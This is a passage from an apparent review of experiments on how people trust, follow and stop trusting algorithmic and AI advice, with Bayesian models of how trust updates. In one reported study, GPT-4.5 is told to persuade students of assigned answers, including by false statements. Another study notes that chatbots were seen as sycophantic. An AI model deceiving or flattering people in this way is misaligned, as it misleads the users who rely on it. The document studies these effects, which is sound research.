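The design requires many participants because each person makes only one first decision. An experimenter would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% compliance. Averaging over dozens of decisions per person requires far fewer participants, which may be why so many studies do it, but the average can hide what happened at the start.

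### Algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports the best-known experiments with identical advice. In the first, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their estimate. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that this was the average estimate from people in a past experiment, while others read that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

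People gave the figure more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and the same happened in three further comparisons:

| Task | Human source | Weight of "algorithm" advice | Weight of "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight | Average of past participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Positions in a music chart | 275 participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
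| A person's weight, repeated | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The first experiment meets two of the three requirements. Both groups received identical advice, and each person made a single decision without feedback, so the result cannot come from trust earned during use. The two descriptions were also unusually well matched, since both groups knew that the number rested on other people's guesses and had little objective reason to think one source better than the other.

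Specialists did not expect this result. Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgement and decision making. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give more weight to the human advice.

The first experiment did not include a forecast of accuracy, but participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely their own estimate was to be within 10 pounds of the truth. Before the advice, both groups averaged about 71. Afterwards, the average rose to 80 among those with algorithmic advice and to 75 among those with human advice. The larger rise with algorithmic advice is what we would expect if participants thought the algorithm more accurate, but people who had moved further toward the advice may just have felt more confident in the result.

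Logg and colleagues came closer to measuring expectations in an experiment with 403 people, who were about to estimate a US state's rank by number of departing airline passengers. Before seeing the state's details or making an estimate, participants chose whose answer would determine their bonus. When the choice was between an algorithm's answer and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm's. They then rated their confidence in each, still without having seen any estimates, averaging 3.80 for the algorithm and 2.53 for the other participant.

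These confidence ratings are about the closest the experiments come to measuring a prior expectation, and they fit premise 1 as well as premise 3. But participants gave them after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice. As with the contrast detector, the machine was also introduced more favourably. Participants had read that experienced transportation analysts had developed a "sophisticated model", but they knew almost nothing about the other participant.

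When the alternative was their own answer, the share of Logg's participants choosing the algorithm fell to 66%. This was still a majority, whereas most students in the coupon experiments kept their own answers. The students had already judged 200 slides and may have wanted the reward to reflect that work, but Logg's participants had not yet done any such work. People may be more willing to let a machine decide before they have tried the task themselves, although the tasks and rewards also differed.

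Later experiments have mostly used other tasks. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, people changed their first answer 31% of the time after algorithmic advice and 18% of the time after advice from other people, across 2,772 responses. Measuring changes from people's own answers avoids the problem with agreement rates. If each person gave many responses, though, the comparison is less precise than it would be with 2,772 separate people, since one stubborn person can contribute many refusals.

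In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people exactly where their advice came from. Some received advice from one randomly chosen earlier participant, and others from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 earlier participants. On average, people gave the single participant's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. They had good reason to prefer the algorithm, because an average of 314 guesses is usually much better than one guess. By Logg and colleagues' standard, they should have given the single participant's advice a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 1. They still followed the algorithm far too little, so greater compliance with a machine is not the same as misuse.

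### Whether beliefs about accuracy explain the difference

The weights in the table don't explain why people favoured the algorithm. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, tested one explanation by comparing tasks people might expect AI to do well with one they might expect it to do badly. American participants judged which art period a painting came from, which city a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. Each participant did 32 items of one kind of task.

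Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw advice beside a small icon of a person or a computer, and answered again. The advice came from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, with random adjustments. All participants read that their adviser was 80% accurate and received no feedback on individual answers. The researchers also asked whether an AI or the average person would do better at the task.

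| Task | Who participants thought would do better | Changed answer after "AI" advice | Changed answer after "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art period | AI | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| City | AI | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Income | AI | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| Sarcasm | Human | 34.0% | 39.8% |

People used the AI's advice more often on tasks where they thought AI was better, and the human's more often where they thought people were better. The sarcasm result counts against premise 3 as a general rule, since people followed the same advice less when they thought it came from a machine. But it supports the "therefore" in the premise, because if people simply found it easier to accept help from a machine than from a person, the AI should have had an advantage in all four tasks.

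Individual beliefs also predicted whether people changed their answers. A belief one standard deviation more favourable to the adviser was associated with about 28% higher odds of changing an answer, enough to raise a 46% chance to about 52%. With this belief held constant, the AI label had no clear effect. The belief did not predict how far people moved once they had decided to change their answer. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether to use advice and then how much to use it, and that expectations matter only for the first step.

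Their measure of "using" advice is broader than compliance. It counts any slider movement of more than 3.5% of the slider's length, so it includes people who became surer of an answer the adviser agreed with and the few who moved away from the advice. People who were already certain of an answer the adviser confirmed could not move the slider further, so they counted as ignoring the advice.

There are also reasons to doubt the link with beliefs. Most participants answered the question about AI and people after all 32 items, when using the advice could already have shaped their opinion. This is less of a worry because a smaller group answered both before and after and showed no systematic change. A more serious problem appeared when the researchers repeated the art task and changed only the stated accuracy. When the adviser was described as 80% accurate, people who thought more highly of that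 kind of adviser used the advice more. At 65% the relationship disappeared, and at 95% it reversed. If expectations about AI and people reliably governed compliance, a new accuracy figure might weaken the relationship but should not reverse it.

The percentages are also averages over 32 items. Participants had no feedback, so they could not easily have learned how accurate their adviser was, which makes these averages better evidence about prior expectations than most. They could still have noticed advice that seemed plainly wrong, such as a painting they recognised assigned to the wrong period. Responses to the first item alone would have ruled this out.

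### Professionals with their own expertise

Neither result holds up well for people who make similar judgements for a living. Logg and colleagues gave the same four tasks to 301 people online and 70 US national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts at work. The online participants gave more weight to algorithmic than to human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reports weights of 0.15 to 0.30 for the professionals, even on tasks outside their field, such as forecasting Tesla's sales. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the online participants because they discounted good advice.

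Expertise may not be the whole reason, because the professionals were also older on average and 67 of the 70 were men. But their behaviour fits Dzindolet and colleagues' model if they thought highly of their own judgement.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also found almost no difference when they tested 37 dermatologists, who decided from photographs whether to biopsy a skin lesion. This time the advice came from a real AI model that was right 83% of the time. The dermatologists changed their answers after 29.7% of the advice labelled as AI and 29.8% of the advice labelled as human. Those with more years of practice changed their answers less. With so few dermatologists, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 6 percentage points, the size of the label's effect in the other tasks.

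*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. If Premise 3 holds, it should have reduced accuracy more when attributed to the AI, unless the physicians expected the expert to be as accurate as the AI.

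People can comply equally often with two kinds of adviser but reach their decisions differently. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports an experiment in which participants agreed with algorithmic and human advice equally often but took longer to accept the algorithm's. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold for agreeing or disagreeing. The threshold was higher for algorithmic advice, so people wanted more evidence before accepting or rejecting it. With both kinds of adviser, they started closer to agreement than to disagreement, which is sensible when most of the advice is right.

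This caution is hard to reconcile with the idea that people readily accept a machine's advice because they expect it to make few errors. Under more time pressure, the caution might also have produced a difference in compliance, since people with a higher threshold would more often run out of time before accepting the advice.

### Why an average over a session hides the start

Many experiments report high compliance with an automated aid but don't compare it with compliance with a human adviser. In one of these, *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people tried to find a hostile ship on a simplified radar screen. Each participant steered their own ship and watched how six others moved. The hostile ship was one of the six, and it either closed in on the participant's ship or copied its movements at a distance. From the sixth move onward, an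 aid highlighted the ship it ranked as most likely to be hostile, updating this choice after every move. The aid was right 87% of the time over the whole experiment.

Participants agreed with the aid on 87% of trials overall and on 71% of the trials where it was wrong. Both figures look high, and choosing among six ships produces less accidental agreement than a two-choice task. In earlier studies, people found the answer without help about half the time. At that accuracy, participants whose errors were unrelated to the aid's would have agreed with it by chance on about 45% of trials. To reach 87%, they would have had to switch to the aid's choice in about three quarters of disagreements.

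Patton and colleagues take the lower figure for wrong advice as a sign that people did not agree with the aid blindly or at random. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people who deferred at random would also agree less often when the aid was wrong, since their own answers would match the aid's less often. On the same rough assumptions, someone who gave in to the aid on a random three quarters of disagreements would agree with about 79% of its wrong choices, which is not much higher than the 71% observed.

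The aid's errors and the participants' errors were probably also related. If a participant happened to steer in the same direction as a patrolling ship, the aid could mistake that ship for a hostile one, and the participant could choose the same wrong ship without any influence from the aid.

Even a perfect measure of influence could not show an early effect if it were averaged over the session. The participants used the aid for 16 trials and learned after each one whether their answer was right. They could have averaged 87% compliance by following the aid on all of the first four trials and 83% of the remaining twelve, which would suggest strong initial trust followed by some disappointment. They could also have reached that average by following it on 60% of the first four and 96% of the rest, which would suggest initial doubt that experience overcame.

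Before the 16 trials began, the participants had already used the aid once in practice and completed eight trials alone with feedback, enough to learn how hard the task was. Someone who has just failed half of those eight trials may follow any plausible adviser. No comparison group received the same highlights from a supposed colleague, so we cannot tell how much it mattered that the adviser was automated.

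### Ten correct suggestions before the first error

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, studied radiologists reading breast X-rays with suggestions from a supposed new AI product. The suggestions were grades on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Sánchez reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

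The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Those with moderate experience graded 81.3% and 24.8% correctly, and the most experienced 82.3% and 45.5%. These effects are very large for people doing a version of their own job, whereas the national security professionals ignored most of the advice they were given.

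The figures measure how often the radiologists were wrong, which may differ from how often they complied. BI-RADS has more than two grades, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and choose another wrong grade. We would also need to know how well they graded the same 12 mammograms without help, because some may have been difficult anyway.

The ten correct suggestions are a bigger difficulty for premise 3. If the radiologists could tell that these were right, they had good evidence about the system before it made its first mistake. Suppose radiologists think that a new system is either good, with 90% accuracy, or poor, with 60%. An optimist puts the chance that it is good at 90% and so forecasts 87% accuracy overall, while a sceptic puts the chance at 10% and forecasts 63%. The probability of getting ten cases in a row right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, for a good system and 0.6¹⁰, or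 about 0.6%, for a poor one. After seeing ten correct suggestions, the sceptic should put the chance that the system is good at about 86%. The optimist's accuracy forecast is then 90% and the sceptic's is 86%.

The optimist and the sceptic began 24 percentage points apart, but after ten cases they would have nearly the same reason to follow the eleventh suggestion. If both then accepted a wrong grade, an observer could not tell whether they had trusted the AI from the start or had come to trust it during those cases. The experiment may well show how people respond to a system with a good record, a common situation in hospitals, but that response would reflect trust earned during use.

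Dratsch and colleagues could have measured the prior expectation by making the first suggestion wrong for some radiologists. They would also have needed a group who believed the suggestions came from a colleague.

### First conversations with language models

Compliance with language models is harder to measure because they can argue for their advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the few results that start from the first trial. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, for up to five minutes each and answered again. The researchers told the model to persuade the student of an assigned answer and allowed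 it to make false statements.

The adviser argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations for one group of students, in half of them for a second group, and in none for a third. The students learned the right answer after each conversation, so no group had any evidence about the adviser's record during the first one.

When the adviser disagreed with them in that first conversation, 80% of the students with the accurate adviser switched to its answer, as did 77% of those with the mixed one and 56% of those with the inaccurate one. The first four conversations were about questions on which the students' confidence had averaged 91%. Jones and colleagues assume that a person with confidence *c* would switch by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2, which is less than 5% here and far below all three rates.

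These are high rates of early compliance, though each is based on only about 20 people because the adviser disagreed with roughly half of the students the first time. The adviser's record cannot explain the difference between the groups, but the arguments could. Across all groups, students sided with the adviser in 81% of first disagreements when its answer was true and 61% when it was false, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.083).

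The instructions mentioned only "an advisor", without identifying it as a language model, and warned that it might be wrong, so this compliance cannot simply be attributed to high expectations of AI. Many students probably guessed that the advisor was a language model, and some may have trusted it more for that reason, but the experiment cannot distinguish them from students who found the explanations convincing. A high rate of compliance in the first trial is therefore not enough to support premise 3, because a person who made the same arguments might have persuaded just as many students.

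Another experiment compared conversations to bare hints, in which students read only that an LLM assistant had said a particular answer was correct. Conversations were substantially more persuasive. Both kinds of advice came from a language model, so the arguments or the exchange itself must account for much of the effect.

Jones and colleagues also compared the model with human advisers. Participants followed the model's advice 83% of the time and the humans' advice 65% of the time. Premise 3 predicts this kind of difference, but the human advisers wrote their own messages, and GPT-4.5 may have explained the physics problems better or faster than they did. Part of the gap may also have developed during use, because participants received feedback after each conversation and responded more to a good record from the model than from a person. The researchers could have isolated the effect of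 expectations by showing everyone the model's messages and telling half of them that a person had written the messages.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared language models and people as advisers on a decision without a correct answer. Participants decided about a charitable donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often, but donation decisions did not differ between the three groups.

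Participants seem to have preferred a machine's advice without following it more. Expected accuracy probably matters less for a donation than for a physics question, though, because someone can accept all of a chatbot's facts and still not want to give money away. Similar decisions across the groups also do not prove that individuals ignored their advisers. If one chatbot persuaded its user to give $5 more and another persuaded its user to give $5 less, both users would have complied and the average would be unchanged. To measure compliance, Maier and colleagues would need to compare each decision with the recommendation the participant received and with what the participant had intended to give beforehand.

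## What errors do to trust and compliance

People revise their opinion of an adviser as they watch it succeed and fail. According to premise 4, an error by a machine lowers trust and compliance more than the same error by a person. We can tell whether a reaction is unusually harsh only if we know how much a single error should change someone's opinion of the adviser.

### How far one error should move a belief

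A common model treats a belief about accuracy as a Beta distribution, a curve showing how likely a person thinks each possible accuracy is. Two numbers describe the curve. The mean, *m*, is the accuracy the person expects. The strength, *n*, is the number of observed answers that the belief is worth. Someone with *m* = 0.93 and *n* = 10 is as sure as if she had started with no opinion and then seen ten answers, 9.3 of them correct. Each new answer adds one to the total, so after one error her expected accuracy becomes:

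*mn* / (*n* + 1)

After one correct answer, it becomes (*mn* + 1) / (*n* + 1).

The students in 1999 expected the program to be right on about 93% of slides and the previous participant on about 77%. The table shows how those expectations would change if each adviser made an error and then gave two correct answers.

| Belief | At first | After one error | After two correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
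| Program, *n* = 10 | 93% | 85% | 87% |
| Person, *n* = 10 | 77% | 70% | 75% |
| Program, *n* = 2 | 93% | 62% | 77% |

With *n* = 10 for both, the error lowers belief in the program by 8.5 percentage points and belief in the person by 7. The drop is larger for the program, consistent with premise 4, but only because belief in the program started higher. Both beliefs shrink by one eleventh, and belief in the program stays well above belief in the person. If the two beliefs are equally strong and the advisers have identical records, belief in the program can never fall below belief in the person.

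The order reverses if the student holds her belief about the program weakly, which is plausible because she has probably seen many people look for things but never a contrast detector. With *n* = 2 for the program alone, one error lowers her estimate for the program to 62%, below the person's 70%. However, a weak belief also recovers quickly, and after two correct answers the program is slightly ahead again.

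High initial expectations are therefore not enough to make people think worse of a program than of a person with the same record. People must also hold those expectations weakly or overreact to the program's error. Weakly held expectations alone won't keep people distrustful if the program goes on to do well.

An apparent overreaction to an error can be reasonable if the student suspects that the program may be broken. Suppose she thinks a working detector is right 95% of the time and a broken one 50%, and puts the chance that this one is broken at 5%, so she expects about 93% accuracy overall. The detector then misses a soldier in plain view, which she thinks a working detector would do on 1% of such slides and a broken one on half. Her estimate of the chance that it is broken should rise to 72%, and her expected accuracy should fall to 62%. The same miss by a person will worry her less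 if she doesn't believe that people break down in this way.

Compliance may change by a different amount than trust. Suppose students follow any adviser they consider more accurate than themselves, and *n* = 10 for both advisers. An error by the program changes the behaviour only of students who rate their own accuracy between 85% and 93%. An error by the person affects only those who rate themselves between 70% and 77%. The program could lose more or fewer followers than the person, depending on how many students fall into each range. A student who rates herself at 80% never followed the person, so the person's errors can't reduce her compliance.

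### Beliefs that move half as far as they should

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people's beliefs with this model. Its 240 American participants worked with a simulated AI on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical (where the AI was right 30% of the time), planning a day's travel (60%) and answering questions about pictures (90%). The order of the tasks varied, and each participant did ten trials of each, for a total of 7,200.

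On each trial, participants chose whether to answer for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. Because they saw the AI's answer whatever they chose, people who never used it still learned how good it was.

To calculate the model's step, the researchers needed to know how strongly each person held their belief. Before each task, they asked participants what they would think of the AI if its next answer were correct and if it were wrong. Someone who expects 80% accuracy and says an error would lower this to 72% has a belief strength of 9, since 0.80 × 9/10 = 0.72. If they are consistent, they should also say that a correct answer would raise it to 82%.

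Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as the model required. When the model required a fall of 8 points, participants lowered their estimates by about 4. Other ways of estimating the strength of their beliefs gave figures between 0.47 and 0.49. Psychologists call this conservatism, and have observed it in tasks without machines since at least the 1960s.

The exact fraction is less certain than the agreement between these figures suggests. Many participants gave answers to the hypothetical questions that were out of range or inconsistent, such as expecting more of the AI after an error than after a correct answer. The strictest check left only 3,430 updates for the main analysis. Even answers that passed may have been rough guesses, and errors in the estimated strengths would tend to make people look more conservative than they were.

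The 0.52 combines reactions to errors and successes, so it doesn't show that people react to a machine's errors about half as strongly as they should. They could have made most of the required change after errors and very little after successes, and the average might still have been about half. If people did underreact to errors that much, the usual story that users give up after one mistake would look doubtful. There was also no human adviser, so participants might have been even slower to change their minds about a person.

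Biswas and colleagues also found that when participants rated the AI 20 points lower, their odds of letting it answer were about 30% lower, which would reduce a 50% chance to 41%. A single error that lowered someone's rating by 4 points would reduce that chance only to about 48%. The relationship was strongest in the grammar task, where the AI was usually wrong, and weakest in the picture task. Part of it arises because people who think well of AI in general will both rate it higher and use it more. A change in one person's belief could therefore have an even smaller effect. Participants also had to choose before seeing the AI's answer, whereas someone using a decision aid can reject a particular recommendation that looks wrong.

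### Why failures can weigh more than successes

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, separated the effects of an automated aid's successes and failures on trust. They showed 75 adults a series of pictures, then asked which picture in each of 40 pairs they had seen before. Participants chose, saw the aid's recommendation and chose again. After learning whether their final answer was correct, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how accurate it was.

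| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Yang and colleagues found that wrong advice lowered trust two to four times as much as right advice raised it. Earlier experiments found a similar imbalance, but their machines failed only once or twice after long runs of good performance. Yang's study showed that the imbalance persists when errors are common.

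This need not conflict with the conservatism that Biswas and colleagues found, because a person can react too weakly to both successes and failures and still react more to failures. Under the Beta model, if someone expects an aid to be right more than half the time, a failure is more surprising than a success and should change her belief more. If she expects 75% accuracy, a failure should move her belief three times as far as a success. If she expects 93%, it should move her belief 13 times as far.

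When participants' own answers were the same, wrong advice had 2.6 to 3.1 times the effect of right advice. The model would predict ratios in this range for people who expected the aid to be right about 72% to 76% of the time. This match is only suggestive, because a trust rating isn't a forecast of accuracy, but the imbalance by itself is not evidence that people judge machines too harshly.

Some of the other differences are harder to justify. When participants had been right at first, their trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points after they followed wrong advice and by 3.7 after they resisted it, although the aid had made the same error in both cases. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. Participants may also have followed the aid mainly when they trusted it more, which left more trust to lose. But that would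 explain the whole difference only if their trust had been about a third higher when they followed it.

These averages leave out participants' first reactions. Participants first rated their trust after the first of the 40 trials, so the experiment could not measure how that trial changed it. They had also already completed four practice trials with the aid. If the first error someone sees damages trust the most, this experiment would have missed some of that damage.

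### The pull of the latest answer

In the Beta model, each new answer matters less than the one before, because the person has more evidence to weigh it against. Many people don't seem to learn like this. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid. After each of 120 to 160 decisions, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that its next answer would be correct. The researchers tested eight models on data from 240 students, and for 83% of them one model fitted clearly better than the rest.

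The Beta model fitted best for between 0% and 9% of these students, depending on the condition. It assumes that an aid's accuracy never changes, but the accuracy did change in most conditions. Even when the aid was 75% accurate throughout, though, the Beta model fitted best for only 4%. The most successful model overall was a version of the delta rule, in which a person moves a fixed fraction of the way from the current estimate toward the latest result, however many results they have already seen.

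Someone who always moves her estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward the latest result can underreact to early errors and overreact to later ones. Suppose she expects 90% accuracy with a strength of 10, and the first answer is an error. Under the Beta model, her estimate should fall by 8.2 points. If she moves 5% of the way toward each result, it falls by 4.5 points, about half as much. Now suppose that 30 answers later she still expects 90% accuracy and sees another error. Her estimate should now fall by only 2.2 points, but it again falls by 4.5, about twice as much as it should. Biswas and colleagues gave people ten trials per task and found underreaction. Longer experiments could find overreaction in the same people.

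The best version of the delta rule has a slow estimate and a fast one. People normally report the slow estimate, but switch to the fast one when the gap between the two is large enough to suggest that the aid has changed. With the average settings for students whose aid stayed at 75%, someone who begins at 93% reports 52% after one error, then 92% if the next answer is correct. Averages can't describe every student, but the example shows that researchers who ask for a rating immediately after an error could record a collapse in confidence that disappears one trial later.

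Strickland and colleagues also found that, depending on the condition, the best model for 7% to 47% of the students with clear results included no learning. Premise 4 can't apply to someone whose estimate doesn't respond to errors.

Not all of the students started with high expectations, either. In the two experiments where nobody told them how accurate the aid was, their average starting estimates were between 58% and 78%, according to the model. These figures don't contradict the 1999 forecasts, because choosing correctly among six kinds of ship is harder than saying whether a soldier is present. But people who start with these expectations have much less room for disappointment than people who start at 93%.

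### Distrust of reliable aids

The soldier task provided some of the best-known evidence that errors do lasting harm to trust. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reported three studies in which students at first considered the automated aid trustworthy and reliable, but distrusted even reliable aids after seeing them make errors. Students who were told why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust.

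Distrust of a reliable aid is better evidence of overreaction than a large fall in trust is. A student who expected a nearly perfect aid should lower her opinion of it after seeing mistakes, perhaps by a lot. But if the aid is still good, her opinion should remain reasonably high. The result doesn't show whether students would have judged a person less harshly for the same mistakes, which is the comparison premise 4 requires.

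The explanation may have had its effect because some students had assumed that an aid that errs must be broken. In the earlier example, a missed soldier in plain view lowered the accuracy the student expected of the detector from 93% to 62%. If she had learned beforehand that the program looks for contrasts, she would have known that even a working detector misses 30% of soldiers whose uniforms match the background, however obvious they are to a person. The same miss would then raise the chance that the detector is broken only from 5% to 8%, and she would still expect about 91% accuracy.

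By the same reasoning, an explanation can create unwarranted trust. If the detector is broken, the explanation gives her an innocent reason for its mistakes, and she may keep following it. To help her tell a broken detector from a working one, the explanation would have to say when errors are likely, so that she could notice mistakes it didn't cover. Dzindolet and colleagues found that the explanation increased students' reliance on the aid as well as their stated trust in it.

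### Aids that improve or get worse

Automated aids may improve with more data or get worse in unfamiliar conditions. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues studied such changes in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. Over 300 trials, people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange, with a recommendation from an aid. For one group the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and for another it fell from 100% to 50%.

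Trust fell in both groups. In a second experiment, the aid started at 70% and rose to 100%, and trust increased. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover once someone has used an unreliable system, and suggest that people should begin using automation only when it is reliable enough.

The conclusion is reasonable advice, but the experiments are weak evidence about errors. Participants never learned whether they or the aid had been right, and the images were 51% one colour and 49% the other, so they could seldom be sure that the aid was wrong. Those who started with the 50% aid may have lost trust because it often disagreed with them, or because they were tired of the task. They also reported more trust during the first 50 trials than those who started with the 70% aid, even though their own aid performed at chance. Some of their later decline in trust may just have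 corrected an unusually high start.

Two later experiments used almost the same task. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 people to answer before seeing the aid's recommendation, then let them change their answers. Trust stayed about the same whether the aid was improving or getting worse. But people tended to switch to the aid's answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse, although neither trend was clear by itself.

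People could have switched more often without learning anything about the aid, so the switching does not show that they noticed the change and adjusted their behaviour but not their trust. An aid that is always right contradicts people only when they are wrong, and they are probably less sure of those answers. An aid that is right half the time also contradicts many correct answers, some of which people are confident about. Someone who switches only when she is unsure would therefore switch more often with the better aid, even if her opinion of it never changed.

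Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people the correct answer after every trial. Trust again stayed level as the aid's accuracy changed, but it was higher throughout among people who had started with the perfect aid. They still reported more trust in the final block, when their aid was right only half the time and the other group's was always right. The size of this effect is uncertain. The statistical test has 452 error degrees of freedom for only 80 people, so it seems to have treated repeated ratings by one person as independent.

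This pattern suggests that early errors matter more than late ones, the opposite of what Strickland and colleagues found. In the Beta model, order does not affect the final belief. Someone who starts at 93% with a strength of 10 and sees eight correct answers and two errors ends at 86.5%, whether the errors come first or last. But if the errors come first, her belief drops to 77.5% after the second one, so she may reject several good recommendations before it recovers.

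Biswas and colleagues cite work by Nourani and others (2020) in which first impressions of an AI system influenced what users expected of it and how they relied on it. They also cite Tolmeijer and others (2021) as evidence that people's perceptions continue to change afterwards.

The results may conflict partly because researchers asked different questions. In the ship experiments, participants estimated the probability that the aid's next answer would be correct, which draws attention to its latest performance. In the colour experiments, they were asked every ten trials whether they could trust the system. A person might lower her forecast after one bad answer without changing her general view of the aid. She might also keep giving much the same trust rating out of habit, especially if asked for it 30 times.

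### Whether people forgive humans more

The phrase "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who offered people incentives to make accurate forecasts. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* quotes their main finding that seeing an algorithm err made people less confident in it and less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster. This happened in two areas, and in one of them the human forecasters produced nearly twice as much error as the algorithm.

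In *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, Dreslin and Baweja describe five experiments in which over 2,000 participants forecast how well graduate students would perform and how US states ranked by airline passengers. Human forecasters made 15% to 29% more error than the algorithm for the students, and 90% to 97% more for the airline rankings. Participants chose the human even after seeing that the algorithm performed better.

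As in the soldier task, correcting an inflated expectation could remove people's preference for the machine, but it would not make them prefer a less accurate human. Preferring the worse forecaster suggests that people either overreacted to the algorithm's mistakes or favoured the human for some reason besides accuracy.

We can't use the Beta model to work out exactly how strongly they should have reacted, because it counts answers as either right or wrong. A forecast of a student's performance is nearly always off by something, so someone who treats every miss as an error will soon count many errors by even an excellent algorithm. To compare two forecasters fairly, she needs to consider how large their errors are as well as how often they miss.

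A test of premise 4 also has to compare the algorithm's forecasts with another person's, not with the participant's own. People choosing between an algorithm and their own forecasts may want credit for their own work, like the students who staked their coupons on their own answers. That would reduce their reliance on the algorithm even if they forgave its errors as readily as another person's.

Researchers define algorithm aversion differently. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* explains that some use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others use it whenever people disapprove of an algorithm that might be better. By the second definition, someone can be averse to an algorithm before it has made any mistakes. A finding of algorithm aversion therefore supports premise 4 only if the aversion grows after errors,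 and by more than it would for a human adviser.

### A larger fall or a lower final level

Premise 4 is about how far trust and compliance fall after an error, but many of the choices cited to support it show only where they end up. Suppose trust in a machine falls from 90 to 70 after an error, while trust in a person falls from 70 to 60. The machine has lost twice as much trust but is still trusted more. If trust in the machine instead falls from 60 to 50 and trust in the person from 80 to 70, the machine ends up trusted much less, even though both lost the same amount.

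The second pattern is closer to the Berlin results, in which people trusted the human expert more than the AI but did not forgive the expert more readily. Someone who saw only the final ratings could easily think people were less forgiving of the AI.

The choices that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey observed also show a final level, so to use them as evidence about forgiveness, we need to compare them with choices by people who haven't seen the algorithm at work. They made this comparison for the algorithm and found that people who had seen it make errors were less likely to choose it. A complete test of premise 4 would also measure how much people's confidence in the human fell after they saw that human's errors.

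The clearest signs that people favour a person over a machine are the greater disuse of automated aids that Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues reported in 2002 and the choices people made in the forecasting experiments. In both cases, people decided whose answers to use after seeing evidence of performance, whereas Rieger and colleagues followed people's reactions while they were using an adviser. People may be fairly forgiving of errors from one decision to the next, but less willing to hand over a decision to a machine they know makes mistakes.

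Dreslin and Baweja suggest reasons why people might forgive humans more than machines. One is the familiar idea that people expect perfection from computers but not from colleagues. People may also see their colleagues trying to improve, or feel less guilty about a bad outcome if they can blame the machine. If people are disappointed because they expected perfection, an error should reduce trust whether or not they acted on it. If they want someone to blame, trust should fall more when they followed the bad advice, as Yang and colleagues found. But people might also blame a human adviser, possibly more than a machine, since a person can accept responsibility.

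Little direct evidence supports these explanations. Dreslin and Baweja looked for studies since 2010 of how errors by AI or similar decision support affect trust, and only three met their criteria. One was the 2015 paper. In the other two, as Dreslin and Baweja describe them, people worked with a machine but not with a human adviser. In one of these two, 30 people inspected drinking glasses with an aid whose accuracy varied from 30% to 90%. Their trust began below the aid's accuracy and gradually approached it, so their expectations were not inflated at the start.

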